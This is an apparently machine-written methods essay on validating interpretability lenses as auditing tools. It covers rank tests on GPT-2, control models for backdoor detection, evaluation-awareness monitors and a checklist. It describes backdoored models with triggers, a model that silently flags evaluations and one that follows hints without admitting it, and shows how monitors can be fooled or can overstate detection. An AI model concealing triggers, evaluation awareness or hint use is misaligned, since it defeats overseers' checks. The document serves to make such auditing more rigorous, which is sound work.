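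The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token at each of 11 layers, on 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at every layer. In early layers its median rank was at worst 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands. Gurnee and colleagues did not design the J-lens to match the model's next token. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further on, which are closer to its purpose, by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's top token higher than the logit lens did at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

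Inflated scores, which a temperature would correct, could account for some of the 8 to 9 nats, but they can't explain the ranks. Sample size doesn't explain the ranks either, because fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, so attention sinks did much more damage here than on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens still lost at every layer with those positions left out. This result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small models, but it doesn't test whether the lens recovers intermediate steps.

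The experimenter then tested how much of either lens's success came from predicting common words. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation. These amounts correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, out of 50,257 tokens, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Much of the logit lens's original rank therefore came from a constant that favours tokens such as commas and "the", so that rank overstates how well the first layer's activations predict the next word. The J-lens was still behind the logit lens at all 11 layers after the subtraction.

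One variation of the J-lens, which kept only the largest 1 percent of its matrix entries, beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers in the ranking test, but it barely used its input. Those entries belonged mostly to two coordinates with abnormally large values. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, and the top five were all filler such as commas and spaces. The lens scored well because filler is often the right next token. Counting the distinct top tokens takes a minute and would reveal any lens that returns the same few tokens whatever the input.

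### A control model for every backdoor

A readout can respond to its input and still mislead an auditor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore pairs each backdoored model with a control model. The control is trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method reports a backdoor in the control too, it is detecting the training data rather than a backdoor.

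These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. The first involved a backdoor that turns off refusals when the trigger appears. In a version trained with LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to the existing weights, decoding the weight changes with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first. Refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The readout correctly showed that training had changed something about refusals, but it was not evidence of a hidden trigger.

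The other false detection came from a search for the triggers, which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly each token matches the directions that the changed weights respond to. For three of the five backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second. A variant with random directions ranked the same triggers no higher than 4,420th, so chance can't explain the result. But the search also ranked the triggers high in the control models, which had been trained to recognise the trigger but not to act on it as the backdoored models did. A comparison with random directions alone would have missed this error.

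The other four backdoors passed the same test on the behaviour side, since no method ranked their target words (such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales) high in the control. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same readout as the backdoored one, as the study points out, so even a matched control doesn't show that a change is malicious.

Longer lists of target words are also more likely to produce a high rank by chance. The study uses one word for one backdoor and 15 for another, and one of its scores is the best rank of any target word in any layer. The weight-based methods produce 16 lists at each of 24 layers. If all 384 lists were random and independent, the best rank would be about 190th out of 72,558 for a single word and about 13th for a set of 15. The study's main score combines the layers and is much harder to pass by chance, but a "top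 20 in some layer" result means little without this calculation.

### Word lists and prompt wording

The choice of words can also determine whether a monitor seems to work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests the J-lens on a model that had learned to print a special symbol when it recognises an evaluation. With a word list whose only evaluation words were "fictional" and "simulation", the lens predicted the symbol with a median AUC of 0.531. An extended list raised this to 0.717. The extended list uses dozens of words, and the total for words about deployment, such as "customer" and "production", is subtracted from the total for words about evaluation.

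The improvement is probably real in part, but 0.717 is the best of 22 readouts, taken at the best of 11 positions. The study's neutral controls indicate roughly how much such searching can raise a score. For linear probes, which score an activation along one fitted direction, the study put 12 unrelated directions through the same layer selection. At the position where the methods did best, the 95th percentile of the unrelated directions' scores was 0.692. The best real probe scored 0.661, so an unrelated direction could have matched it. The 0.692 figure is only a rough guide for the J-lens readouts, because they used a fixed range of layers.

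In one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The J-lens with the longer list scored 0.975 at the first token of the prompt, which on its own would look like near-perfect detection of evaluation awareness. Without this benchmark, the longer list still raises the median at the best position from 0.519 to 0.657, but the monitor is weaker than 0.717 suggests.

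A forum commenter describes another detector test, on a model that sometimes follows hints without admitting it. On new data, the J-lens reached an AUC of 0.746 and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin set in advance. As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The J-lens then scored 0.591, which the commenter called chance.

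The reported interval for the control's score of 0.591 is 0.532 to 0.659. If this is an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval, it excludes 0.5, so something in the questions themselves, perhaps their difficulty, partly predicted the labels. The 0.746 should then be compared with 0.591, not 0.5. A forum comment is weak evidence about the J-lens in general, but it is easy to mistake 0.591 for chance, because it is close to 0.5 and the control was supposed to score near 0.5.

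### A checklist

The checks run roughly from cheap to expensive, and a lens that fails an early one will often produce meaningless scores later.

1. **Test the code.** Replace the translator with the identity and confirm that the result equals the logit lens. Apply the logit lens to the final layer and confirm that it equals the model's output. This catches programming errors.
2. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the reference for correctness, the words, the layers, the positions and the length of the list. This catches results that are merely the best of many attempts.
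3. **Shuffle the activations and count distinct top tokens.** If scores hardly change when readouts come from the wrong texts, or the same few tokens always come first, the lens is nearly blind to its input.
4. **Compare average readouts with average outputs, and repeat rank tests without any fixed token scores.** This catches token bias and success that comes from word frequency.
5. **Report ECE together with the AUC, separately for each kind of input.** ECE catches confidence that is too high or too low, and the AUC catches confidence that is right on average but can't tell good readouts from bad. Temperature can correct the former but leaves every wrong token in its place.
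6. **Run a classifier on the text alone.** If it does as well as the lens, the lens may only be picking up the wording of the prompt.
7. **Use matched prompts or control models.** These share everything with the real cases except the property in question. They catch readouts that respond to the topic or the training data.
8. **Look for decoys as well as known intermediate steps.** Missing steps reveal a lens that skips ahead to the answer. Plausible wrong words that appear just as often reveal hallucinated readouts.
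9. **Edit the activation, and make a random edit of the same size.** This catches content that a lens can read but the model doesn't use. In the swap tests on facts by Zahedi and colleagues, random edits succeeded on at most 1 percent of pairs, so the size of the change couldn't explain the J-lens's success.
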